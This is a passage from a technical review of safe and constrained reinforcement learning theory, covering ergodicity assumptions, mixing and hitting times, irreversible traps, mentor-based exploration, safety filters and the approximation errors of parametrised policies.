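Both are worst cases over all policies the learner might use. The table gives them for the slow two-state chain above and for three chains from the introduction, in which an agent moves in and out of a monitored area.

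| Chain | Mixing time | Hitting time |
|---|---|---|
| switches with probability 0.01 | 69 | 2 |
| leaves with probability 0.2, enters with 0.1 | 5 | 3 |
| never leaves, enters with probability 0.1 | 20 | infinite |
| alternates at every step | infinite | 2 |

Ergodicity rules out the cases in the last two rows. If there are finitely many states and actions, it also makes the worst case over all policies finite.

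The algorithm uses the mixing time, t_mix, to decide how much data to discard. When it measures the constraint, it ignores the first 4·t_mix·log₂(T) steps of each epoch, where T is the length of the whole run. The bias of the measurement is then at most 1/T². Discarding early steps is much more effective than lengthening the epoch. In the two-state example, an average over 1,000 steps has an error of 0.025, but an average over just the last 500 has an error of about 0.000002.

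Discarding data has a drawback, because λ no longer keeps a full record of the agent's shortfall. The agent still has to meet the requirement during the discarded steps. The proof therefore bounds the effect of each policy change separately, using the fact that the starting state can shift the total reward by only a few multiples of t_mix. (In the two-state example the shift is the 25 steps found earlier.)

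The hitting time matters because the learner also has to estimate how good each action is in each state. The algorithm does this by searching the epoch for visits to that state, so every epoch must be long enough to contain many visits to even the rarest one. Aggarwal and colleagues set the epoch length to

H = 16 · t_hit · t_mix · T^(2/5) · (log₂ T)².

If the slow two-state chain is the worst case, this epoch is longer than the whole run unless T is at least about 60 billion steps. A run of a trillion steps allows only four policy updates. The hitting time is also at least the number of states, since the least-visited of a million states gets at most a millionth of the agent's time. This undercuts one attraction of the method, that it can handle large state spaces by representing policies with a limited number of parameters.

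With these epochs, the average loss of main reward and the average constraint violation both shrink like T^(−1/5), up to logarithmic factors and an error due to the limited policy class. The leading term in the bound on main-reward loss is proportional to t_mix, so an environment that takes twice as long to settle needs 32 times as many steps for the same bound. The violation bound contains a term proportional to t_mix · t_hit / C, where C is the margin of strict feasibility.

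### A constant set by the worst policy

Aggarwal and colleagues also study model-based algorithms, which estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. Here the important quantity is the maximum reach time T_M, the longest expected time to get from one state to another under any policy. The total main reward lost over the run is at most of order

T_M · S · √(AT) / C

with S states and A actions, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that grows only like log T. The constraint violation over the whole run is zero with high probability. A new policy needs time to settle, so the authors keep the number of policy changes low. The learner replans only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which happens at most about SA log T times.

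They tested the algorithms on a queue that holds up to five customers. At each step the controller picks a service probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and an arrival probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The transition probabilities in the paper imply that a full queue takes about 59,000 steps on average to empty if the controller always chooses the slowest service and the fastest arrivals. T_M is therefore about 59,000, although the queue has only six possible lengths.

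The runs lasted 500,000 steps. With S = 6 and A = 16, the expression T_M·S·√(AT) comes to about a billion, but a learner whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can lose at most 500,000. The theorem also assumes a margin of at least S·T_M·√(A log T / T), which is more than 7,000 here. Costs in the theorem lie between −1 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1, and the condition can hold only in runs of about 65 trillion steps or more.

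The algorithms did much better than this. One quickly came close to the best constrained reward without violating the constraints. The huge constant comes from a policy that keeps the queue full, which the learner has good reason to avoid. Because the theorem makes an assumption about every policy, its bound depends on the worst one, even if the learner never uses it.

### When the mixing time is unknown

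The model-free algorithm of Aggarwal and colleagues requires the learner to know the values of t_mix and t_hit in advance, not just that they are finite. If the learner underestimates t_mix, it discards too few steps and some of the bias returns. An overestimate is safer but makes the epochs longer. As of 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues knew of methods that avoid this requirement only for problems without constraints.

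*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to constrained problems where the mixing time, t_mix, is unknown. If the learner does know t_mix, the reward gap and the constraint violation both shrink like 1/√T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps, compared with 10 billion at the earlier rate of T^(−1/5).

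If the learner does not know t_mix, the rate becomes 1/T^(0.5−ε), where ε is a small positive number, provided that T is at least of order t_mix^(2/ε). The rate looks almost as good when ε is small, but the minimum run length is then enormous:

| ε | Rate | Minimum run if t_mix = 10 | Minimum run if t_mix = 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | T^(−0.4) | 10²⁰ | 6 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.25 | T^(−0.25) | 10⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
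| 0.4 | T^(−0.1) | 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁹ |

These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and the algorithm may work well long before the theorem applies. But unless the chain mixes very fast, the guarantee that doesn't require knowing t_mix is mostly of theoretical interest. Both versions also require a finite mixing time, so Xu and colleagues relax the assumption about what the learner knows but still assume that the chain settles down.

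### Ergodicity by convention

Authors often justify assuming ergodicity by noting that others assume it too. Aggarwal and colleagues call it "a common assumption in the literature" and cite two earlier papers. They give the same kind of justification for assuming that the learner knows t_mix and t_hit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues support their assumption of unbiased sampling by citing a standard textbook, in which sampling from the stationary distribution is a common hypothesis for tasks that continue indefinitely. Ding and colleagues explained in their published reply to the 2020 NeurIPS reviewers that they had used ergodicity implicitly, as is standard.

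Theorems that share an assumption are easier to compare, but convention gives no reason to think that a particular environment is ergodic. Leaving the assumption implicit is worse. Ding and colleagues study discounted reward, which is well defined for any chain, so readers would have to work out for themselves where the theorem relies on ergodicity.

For the queue, a better justification takes only a few lines. Every available service and arrival probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the queue can grow unless it is full and shrink unless it is empty. It can also stay the same length for a step, which rules out cycles. The chain is therefore ergodic under every policy.

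The same check shows that the property can fail if the controller has an off switch, as real controllers often do. If the controller could also stop serving altogether, a policy that never serves would fill the queue and keep it full, so the chain would be unichain but not ergodic. If the controller could also stop arrivals, the queue could stay at any of its six lengths forever, giving six separate recurrent sets.

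Aggarwal and colleagues use a prior to obtain ergodicity in one of their model-based algorithms. The learner draws a random model of the environment from its current beliefs, plans with that model, and updates its beliefs as it gathers data. They assume a Dirichlet prior over the transition probabilities, which gives every transition a positive probability, so every model the learner draws is ergodic.

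In the queue, however, the length can change by at most one customer per step, so most transitions are impossible and the prior assigns zero probability to the true environment. The paper notes that the true probabilities did not come from a Dirichlet distribution and treats the algorithm's success as a sign of robustness. That interpretation is fair for the queue, which is ergodic anyway, but it would not carry over to an environment with states that the agent can never leave, because every model the learner draws would contain a way out.

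### Weaker conditions

Some theorems avoid assuming ergodicity by working in episodes. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that if the environment resets after every episode, no chain has to settle into a long-run pattern. The episodic results of Müller and colleagues and of Zuo and colleagues therefore do not need the assumption. For an agent that runs without resets, the main alternatives to ergodicity are the unichain and weakly communicating conditions.

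In a unichain environment, the long-run average still doesn't depend on the starting state, but a policy may leave some states and never return to them. In the earlier table, the agent that enters the monitored area and never leaves has a mixing time of 20 and an infinite hitting time. Its long-run reward is easy to measure because the mixing time is short, but learning what it should do outside the area is hard because it stops collecting data there under this policy. An algorithm whose epoch length is proportional to t_hit cannot handle this case.

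The weakly communicating condition is weaker still. It allows some states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The agent must be able to get from any one of the remaining states to any other under some policy. The three-place monitoring problem satisfies this condition, although it isn't unichain. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, weakly communicating environments are the largest class for which one can hope to prove guarantees that hold for every member.

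Under this condition, a policy's long-run average may depend on where the agent starts, and no single bound on how much the start matters holds for all policies. But some optimal policy has the same long-run reward and cost from every start. A 2022 algorithm by Chen and others relies on this fact (this is not the paper by Chen, Dong and Wang discussed earlier). Aggarwal and colleagues present the algorithm in detail.

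The algorithm divides the run into short episodes without resetting the environment. At the start of each episode, it plans from its current state to the end of the episode, using the most favourable model that fits the data. If the true model is among those that fit, the planned reward is at least as high as what the optimal policy would earn in that episode. The loss from planning over a short episode depends on the span of the optimal policy, which is the most that the starting state can change the policy's total reward.

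In the monitoring problem, the optimal policy flips a fair coin in every state. An agent that starts in R₀ instead of R₁ spends an expected 2/3 of a step more in R₀ over the whole run, so the span for the main reward is 2/3. For the requirement on R₁, starting in R₁ instead of R₂ is worth two steps, so the span is 2. The maximum reach time T_M is infinite because an agent that stays in R₁ never reaches R₂. A bound that uses the span is therefore much more informative here than one that uses T_M.

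The learner has to know the span for the constraint because the algorithm lets each episode fall short of the requirement by that amount. Without this allowance, the optimal policy might not satisfy the planning constraint when an episode begins in an unfavourable state. With a single requirement on R₁, a run of a million steps would have episodes of 39 steps, so an allowance of two steps per episode would be about 5% of the agent's time. In a run of a billion steps, the episodes would be about ten times longer and the allowance would fall to about 0.5%.

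Weaker conditions lead to weaker guarantees, at least in the results that Aggarwal and colleagues cover. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the error due to a limited policy class.

| Environment | Type of algorithm | Total reward lost over T steps | Total violation | Loss for T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ergodic | model-based | √T | 0 | 1,000 |
| ergodic | model-free, parameterised policies | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) | 63,000 |
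| weakly communicating | model-based | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| weakly communicating | model-free | no guarantee known in 2024 | no guarantee known in 2024 | – |

The rate of Xu and colleagues corresponds to a total loss of order √T for a model-free method, but it also requires a finite mixing time. No one has shown that loss must grow faster than √T when learning with constraints in weakly communicating environments. Algorithms already achieve √T in these environments without constraints. For the constrained case, Aggarwal and colleagues in 2024 listed as open problems improving on T^(2/3) with a model-based method and proving any useful guarantee for a model-free one. The gap between the first and third rows may therefore be due more to the limits of current proofs than to the difficulty of the problem.

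## Environments in which mistakes cannot be undone

Even the weakly communicating condition requires that an agent can undo almost any mistake. A robot that can break violates it, because nothing leads from the broken state back to the working ones. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object to the weakest definition of ergodicity from the introduction, under which any state can be reached from any other by some policy. They complain that authors present it as "a harmless technical assumption". Algorithms that rely on it can explore by favouring states they have rarely visited, but most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had learned much.

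The objection matters most in safe reinforcement learning, where the assumption rules out the harm that the theorems are meant to prevent. Suppose a robot breaks while a primal-dual method is training it. If it stops earning constraint rewards, the shortfall persists and λ rises at every update, but no policy can bring the long-run average back to the required level.

### Safety as the ability to return

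Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as being able to get home. Suppose a helicopter that is learning to fly starts from a home state s₀, and someone recalls it at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the agent gets back to s₀ from its state at time T) ≥ δ.

This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over possible transition probabilities. If the agent is certain that the environment is ergodic, every policy is δ-safe for every δ, so the constraint matters only where the usual assumption of ergodicity may be false.

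The return policy has to be the same for every environment that the agent considers possible. Suppose the way home is either left or right, with equal probability, and the wrong choice is fatal. Each environment has a way home, but any single policy gets the agent home only half the time.

Planning with average transition probabilities is not enough either. Suppose an agent can drop down a ledge and believes with probability 0.8 that it could climb back. If the ledge is too high, every attempt will fail, so the probability of ever getting back is 0.8 no matter how often the agent tries. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get back.

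Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x or y or not z". Moldovan and Abbeel construct an environment in which the way home passes through one gate per clause. Each gate has three passages, one for each part of the clause, and a passage is open only if that part is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely. It has a chance of getting home only if some assignment opens a passage in every gate, so determining whether it has a chance solves the 3SAT problem.

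They therefore replace the condition with a stricter one that is easier to compute. The agent plans with the average transition probabilities p but pays a penalty for uncertainty at each step:

σ(s,a) = Σ_s′ E( min(0, P(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a)) ),

where P is the unknown true probability. They prove that the resulting value never exceeds the true probability of returning. In the ledge example the penalty is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. The averaged model needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated probability of returning is 0.6. The method thus estimates the risk of getting stuck as 0.4 instead of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grid experiments.

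The algorithm first finds the best return policy in this penalised model, which is an ordinary MDP. Choosing an exploration policy then means solving a CMDP with the single constraint V₁(π) ≥ δ. In a test, a simulated rover used the method to explore a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
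|---|---|
| 0 (no constraint) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than any of the cautious rovers. The results come from a single area, but they show that a safety constraint can help exploration when the environment is not ergodic.

The strong assumption is now that the agent's belief is roughly accurate. Under the rover's belief, the heights of different squares are independent and normally distributed around satellite measurements. The belief also leaves out hazards such as loose sand. If the belief is badly wrong, the estimated probability of returning is badly wrong too. But the belief is easier to check than ergodicity. The rover can compare predicted and measured heights on ground where it can drive safely, but to find out by trial whether a mistake can be undone, it has to make the mistake.

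The published pseudocode treats the agent's current position as its new home at every step, so the level δ limits the risk of each new plan, not the risk of the whole expedition. A rover that used a full 2% allowance 100 times would have only a 13% chance of not getting stuck.

### How a small risk adds up

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a delivery robot. A delivery earns 100 points, and the robot loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, and every such trip carries a 1% risk that a passer-by permanently wrecks the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 points per trip, and the safe route earns 80.

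| Trips | Chance that a robot on the direct route still works | Expected total, direct route | Total, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8,851 | 40,000 |

On the direct route, the robot makes 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, so its expected lifetime total is 99 × 90 = 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total with its 112th delivery and can keep making deliveries indefinitely.

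The figure of 89 points is misleading because it holds only if the robot is working at the start of every trip. An objective that covers the robot's whole life avoids this error. In the long run, the direct route averages zero points per step and the safe route averages four.

Discounting can bring the error back. With a discount factor of 0.999 and points counted at the end of each trip, the direct route has a discounted value of about 4,440 and the safe route about 3,960. The direct route earns nine points per step while the robot lasts, and its discounted value is higher than the safe route's when the agent's effective horizon is below about 1,240 steps. A theorem about discounted reward can therefore guarantee convergence to a policy that eventually destroys the robot with probability one.

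### Recoverable states and ergodic rewards

Baumann and colleagues also distinguish ergodic states from ergodic rewards. Rewards are ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals a single agent's long-run average, the equality mentioned in the introduction. This equality holds in the limit if the environment is finite, has a single recurrent set and does not cycle periodically.

A robot that always takes the direct route meets this condition, because being destroyed is its only recurrent state. Its average reward over time and the average over all such robots both tend to zero, so rewards can be ergodic even when the robot's behaviour is unsafe. Suppose instead that the robot has to cross the crowd once to reach its depot and uses the safe route afterwards. Then 99% of robots average four points per step and 1% average zero. The mean over all robots is 3.96, which no individual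 robot averages, so these rewards are not ergodic.

Rewards can also be non-ergodic without a trap. In a coin-toss game that Baumann and colleagues discuss, a player starts with 100 and stakes everything in each round. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. The mean grows by 5% per round, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. The mean is 110.25, but only one player in four is ahead. After 100 rounds, the mean is about 13,150 and the median about 0.5, with roughly 14% of players ahead.

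A player who has lost money can always recover it with enough lucky tosses, but almost every player's wealth tends to zero. Because V_i(π) is an expected value, a policy can satisfy a constraint that sets a minimum expected wealth while nearly every player's wealth falls below that minimum.

Average-reward methods don't solve this, because they still take an expectation over outcomes and so would still stake everything. Staking a quarter of one's wealth each round instead makes a typical player's wealth grow by about 0.6% per round. One remedy that Baumann and colleagues review is to transform the returns before training on them. The natural transformation in this game is the logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition. A standard algorithm found a winning policy with a transformation learned from data, but without one it ended with less than it started with. Baumann and colleagues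 caution that researchers have tried such remedies only in fairly simple environments.

### Agents that have to try everything

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can reliably avoid traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one environment, action a earns 1 per step, while action b leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns nothing forever. In the other environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in will, in at least one of them, fall into the trap with a probability of at least one half.

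Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much broader result. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value still achievable from its current situation. This is a modest standard in one respect, since an agent in a trap meets it by making the best of the trap. The theorem has two premises:

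- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments whose rules change over time.
- In the true environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for good. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption.

Under these premises, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to carry out some fixed plan that would cause it with at least a minimum probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the latter incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to harm itself.

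The proof shows that the agent has to try everything:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to carry out a certain plan but does so only n times.
2. Consider an imaginary environment that is identical to the true one until the agent completes the plan once more, after which every reward is maximal. The agent's experience so far is the same in both.
3. In the imaginary environment, carrying out the plan once more would achieve the maximum value. The agent never does this, and by the No Heaven assumption its own value stays below the maximum. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the first premise.
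4. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often. If the plan destroys it with probability 0.01 each time, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts, 0.004% after 1,000, and zero in the limit.

A similar theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. For them, either destruction happens or it stops being regularly accessible, which roughly means that opportunities for it no longer take up a fixed share of the agent's time.

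These theorems do not imply that every learning agent destroys itself. The first premise is extremely demanding, since the agent must do well even in an environment where the thousandth jump off a cliff brings permanent bliss. An agent with prior beliefs can judge such possibilities too unlikely to test. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and another yields nothing until some unknown time, after which it yields 1. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the second action never yielding a reward. Trying that action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it fails at step 100, however, the chance that it will ever yield a reward is at most 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent then does better to stop exploring, although it may never discover the best policy.

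Cohen and colleagues also explain how ergodicity differs from many other simplifying assumptions. An algorithm that assumes normally distributed noise often performs only slightly worse when the noise has another distribution, but one that wrongly assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically, because it assumes that catastrophes cannot happen.

### Asking for help

Instead of testing dangerous actions, an agent can let a more knowledgeable advisor act. In Kosoy's method, the agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's policy. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor. In the two-action example, the agent learns which action is safe after delegating once.

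The guarantee requires that in every state the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. The agent's loss compared with the optimal policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then at most of order (1−γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. The number of times it delegates to the advisor grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring other factors, lengthening the horizon, 1/(1−γ), from 10,000 steps to 100 million reduces the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 and raises the number of delegations from 10 to 100. However, the bound on the loss is also proportional to at least N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, it falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only for horizons longer than about a trillion steps.

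Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not need a finite list of hypotheses. They treat the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. An agent with a payoff of 0.9999 in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Standard online learning only requires the average error per round to tend to zero, which would permit 100 fatal errors in 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues instead want the gap between the mentor's and the agent's probabilities of surviving all rounds to tend to zero, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

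Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe while rarely asking a mentor for help, even if the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty. It becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the standard setting, and if the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. They call this second condition local generalization. It requires that taking the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the payoff by at most L‖x − x′‖, for some constant L that the agent does not need to know. Near a cliff edge, L may have to be very large, since the same step forward can be harmless in one position and fatal a few centimetres away.

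Plaut and colleagues compare their assumptions with those of two CMDP methods, from 2021 and 2024, that guarantee safety during learning. Both methods assume that the agent knows a strictly safe policy in advance, observes its safety costs and periodically returns to a starting state. Their own method needs none of these assumptions, but its guarantee compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of situations. If the agent drives onto thin ice, it is compared with a mentor who is already on the ice. Driving there counts against the agent only if the payoff for that earlier step already reflected the danger.

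Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero. These results assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among the hypotheses the agent considers. Cohen and colleagues accept that letting a mentor veto dangerous actions is better if the mentor can reliably recognise them as they arise. But they believe that in many complex environments a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and be unable to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

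All three methods replace an assumption about the environment with assumptions about the mentor and about what the agent can represent or generalise. The mentor's safety is often easier to check, because the mentor has a track record before the agent acts. If a pilot has made 3,000 flights without a crash, one can be 95% confident that the pilot's crash rate on such flights is below 1 in 1,000. This evidence covers only situations the pilot has met, but Kosoy's theorem requires a safe advisor in every state, including states that only the agent's own unusual behaviour would reach.

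### Blocking unsafe actions

A safety filter is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not make the agent's final policy worse, although researchers have often assumed that filters do.

The designer specifies a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Let Ω⋆ be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in Ω⋆. A perfect filter lets every safe action through unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. If such a filter exists, training starts inside Ω⋆, the environment does not change over time and the rewards are bounded, then three things follow:

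- The agent never leaves Ω⋆, even during training.
- Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges with the filter in place.
- If the trained policy is within ε of optimal in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter gives a policy within ε of the best safe policy.

The last result follows from treating the filter as part of the environment. A safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the best filtered value is at least as high as the best safe value. The filter also makes any policy safe, so the best filtered value cannot be higher. The result depends on the filter being least restrictive, because a filter that blocks some safe actions may block those that the best safe policy uses.

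The definition of a safe action excludes even small risks. A perfect filter would keep the delivery robot out of the crowd whether the chance of destruction were 1% or one in a billion. If every route carried some risk of destruction, Ω⋆ would be empty and the theorem would not apply. Moldovan and Abbeel allow a probability of failure because a very unlucky sequence of events can break almost any real system. Oh and colleagues assume instead that disturbances stay within known limits, as engineers often do when they specify the conditions under which a machine must work.

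The filter also protects only against failures that the designer has listed. A robot might roll unharmed into a valley it can't climb out of and lose most of its future reward. If the valley isn't in the failure set, the filter won't prevent this. Many convergence results for ordinary MDPs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a robot stuck in a valley can do that only if someone carries it back for the next episode.

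A perfect filter is difficult to build in practice. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, whereas their simulated car had more than 40 observation dimensions. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate which states are safe and tested two filters based on it. One relied directly on the network's estimate and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with two unfiltered methods, one of which was a standard CMDP algorithm. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a stop. It had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks.

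With both filters, the final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. This doesn't strictly follow from the theorem, because neither filter is perfect. The simulation-based filter rejects an action whenever its own fallback policy cannot stop the car in time, even if a better fallback policy could. Its safety depends on the simulator being accurate and on a stationary car being safe, as it is in these tasks. Both conditions are much easier to check than whether every mistake is reversible. But a helicopter cannot stop in midair the way a car stops on a road, so its designer would have to find another state known to be safe.

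## Assuming that the policy class is rich enough

Most of the theorems so far let the agent use any policy. In practice, the action probabilities usually come from a neural network, which can represent only some policies, and training finds only some of those. Convergence theorems for such agents assume that the network can approximate any policy the proof needs, and some also assume that training finds nearly the best one.

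Restricting the policies can create a duality gap. In the earlier left-right example, the best acceptable policy is random and earns 0.5. If the agent can only output one fixed action per state, its best acceptable policy is to always stay, which earns 0.25. But for every λ, some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian, so the dual function is unchanged and its minimum is still 0.5. A primal-dual method could find this minimum exactly, although no acceptable policy in the class earns 0.5.

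### The error bound and its size

Paternain and colleagues extend their zero-gap theorem to policies π_θ with a finite list of parameters θ. They call a class of such policies ε-universal if for every policy π it contains some π_θ with

max over states s of Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Let D_θ be the minimum of the dual function when the agent may use only policies in the class. Their Theorem 2 gives

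P⋆ ≥ D_θ ≥ P⋆ − (B₀ + B Σ λ′_i) · ε/(1−γ),

where B₀ and B bound the main and constraint rewards, and λ′ is the optimal λ after raising every requirement by Bε/(1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because errors accumulate. Each step adds a difference of up to ε in the choice of action, and earlier differences may already have led the agent to different states. After t steps the two policies can differ by up to tε, and the discounted average of these differences is at most ε/(1−γ).

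This can matter a lot. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step that it begins on a path, and it can't return once it steps off. Every policy in its class gives each of the two actions, staying on and stepping off, a probability of at least 0.005, so the class is ε-universal with ε = 0.01. Even the best policy in the class steps off with probability 0.005 at each step.

| Discount factor γ | ε/(1−γ) for ε = 0.01 | Share of discounted reward lost on the path |
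|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.999 | 10 | 83% |

With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that loses everything still satisfies a bound of 1, so the theorem is uninformative in the last two rows. The bound isn't wildly pessimistic, though, because the agent on the path does lose a lot. If a wrong step lost the agent only that step's reward, the loss would be 0.5% for every γ. The bound has to hold in both environments, so it reflects the worse one.

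The middle column is a share of the reward range, so it applies to values multiplied by 1−γ. The printed theorem is about the discounted totals themselves, and for those it seems to be wrong. The proof replaces a difference in values with a difference in occupation measures but omits the factor 1/(1−γ) that connects them. On the path with γ = 0.99, the total falls from 100 to about 67, but the printed bound allows a fall of only 1 if no requirement binds. For discounted totals, the error term should be of order ε/(1−γ)².

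### Why the margin matters again

The constants in the bound can be large too. A short argument shows where they come from:

1. Raise every requirement by Bε/(1−γ) and take the best policy for the raised levels.
2. Replace it with the closest policy in the class. This lowers each constraint value by at most Bε/(1−γ), so the new policy still meets the original requirements.
3. The replacement costs up to B₀ε/(1−γ) of main reward, and raising the requirements costs up to Σ λ′_i times the amount of the increase.

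This works only if some policy can meet the raised requirements, so the margin C of strict feasibility must exceed the approximation error. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and C is 0.2. For ε = 0.01, the requirements rise by 0.1, which leaves a margin of 0.1. The weights λ′ can then add up to 10, and the bound on the loss is 11 × 0.1 = 1.1, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. For ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.06.

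Safety requirements often leave much less room. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) want an agent to remain in a safe set through step T with probability at least 1 − δ, which they ensure by requiring the discounted share of safe time to be at least 1 − δγᵀ(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.99982. No share can exceed 1, so the margin is at most 0.00018, and ε has to be below about two millionths. Paternain and colleagues are right that the duality gap becomes arbitrarily small when the parametrisation is "rich enough", which they count as an advantage of their method, but in this example "rich enough" means matching every policy in every state to within about two parts in a million.

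### "Almost no price to pay"

Paternain and colleagues titled the section of their 2019 duality paper containing Theorem 2 with the claim that there is "(almost) no price to pay" for parametrising the policies. In the paper's NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 1 called this "an exaggeration". The reviewer found no mistake in the derivation but pointed out that γ is usually close to 1, which makes ε/(1−γ) large. The reviewer also doubted that training would find the approximation. A universal approximation theorem establishes that suitable parameters exist, but an optimiser may not find them.

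The convergence theorem also assumes that, for every λ, a reinforcement learning algorithm gets within some fixed δ of the highest Lagrangian in the class (this δ is a training error, unrelated to the safety level above). Reviewer 1 considered this unrealistic for deep learning. In their NeurIPS reply, the authors present the theorem as a conditional result that anyone who can solve unconstrained problems well can also solve constrained ones. This reading is reasonable, and δ appears explicitly in the conclusion. But using the same δ for every λ is a strong assumption, because the combined reward grows with λ. If an algorithm always reaches 99% of the best combined reward, the remaining 1% grows too, so no fixed δ works for every λ unless λ is bounded.

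The authors also defended their measure of error, which adds up the differences over all actions in a state. This is less strict than a uniform norm, which requires the two policies' probability densities to be close at every action. Reviewer 1 accepted this but replied that the bound is "still worst-case over the states", and continued to find the section's title too good to be true. For continuous actions, even the less strict measure can be very strict. A policy that always drives at speed 0.500 and one that always drives at 0.501 differ by 2, the maximum, although they may behave almost identically.

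Paternain and colleagues make a more serious concession in their discussion section, which is that most parametrisations in common use are not universal approximators of distributions, because the network usually outputs only a mean and perhaps a variance. Suppose a robot facing a wall must turn left half the time and right half the time. If its steering angle is drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, it can't do this without often driving straight ahead. For such policies, ε stays near 1 or above however large the network is, because a larger network only computes the mean and variance more accurately.

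They also tested coarser policy classes on the problem with the safe and unsafe bridges by merging neighbouring grid squares into blocks in which the agent has to use the same action probabilities. The duality gap grew with block size, and with very coarse blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. They attribute this to a larger ε, but once any squares are merged, ε can only vary between 1 and 1.5. It is at least 1 because no shared choice of probabilities is close to a policy that goes up in one square and right in the other. It is at most 1.5 because choosing each of the four actions with probability 1/4 is within 1.5 of any policy. The experiment supports the general idea that a coarse class reduces reward, but the worst-case ε does not explain by how much.

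### Softmax tables and distribution mismatch

Ding and colleagues separate the exact case from the approximate one. Their exact result is for tabular softmax policies, which have one parameter for each state-action pair:

π(a|s) = exp(θ_sa) / Σ_b exp(θ_sb).

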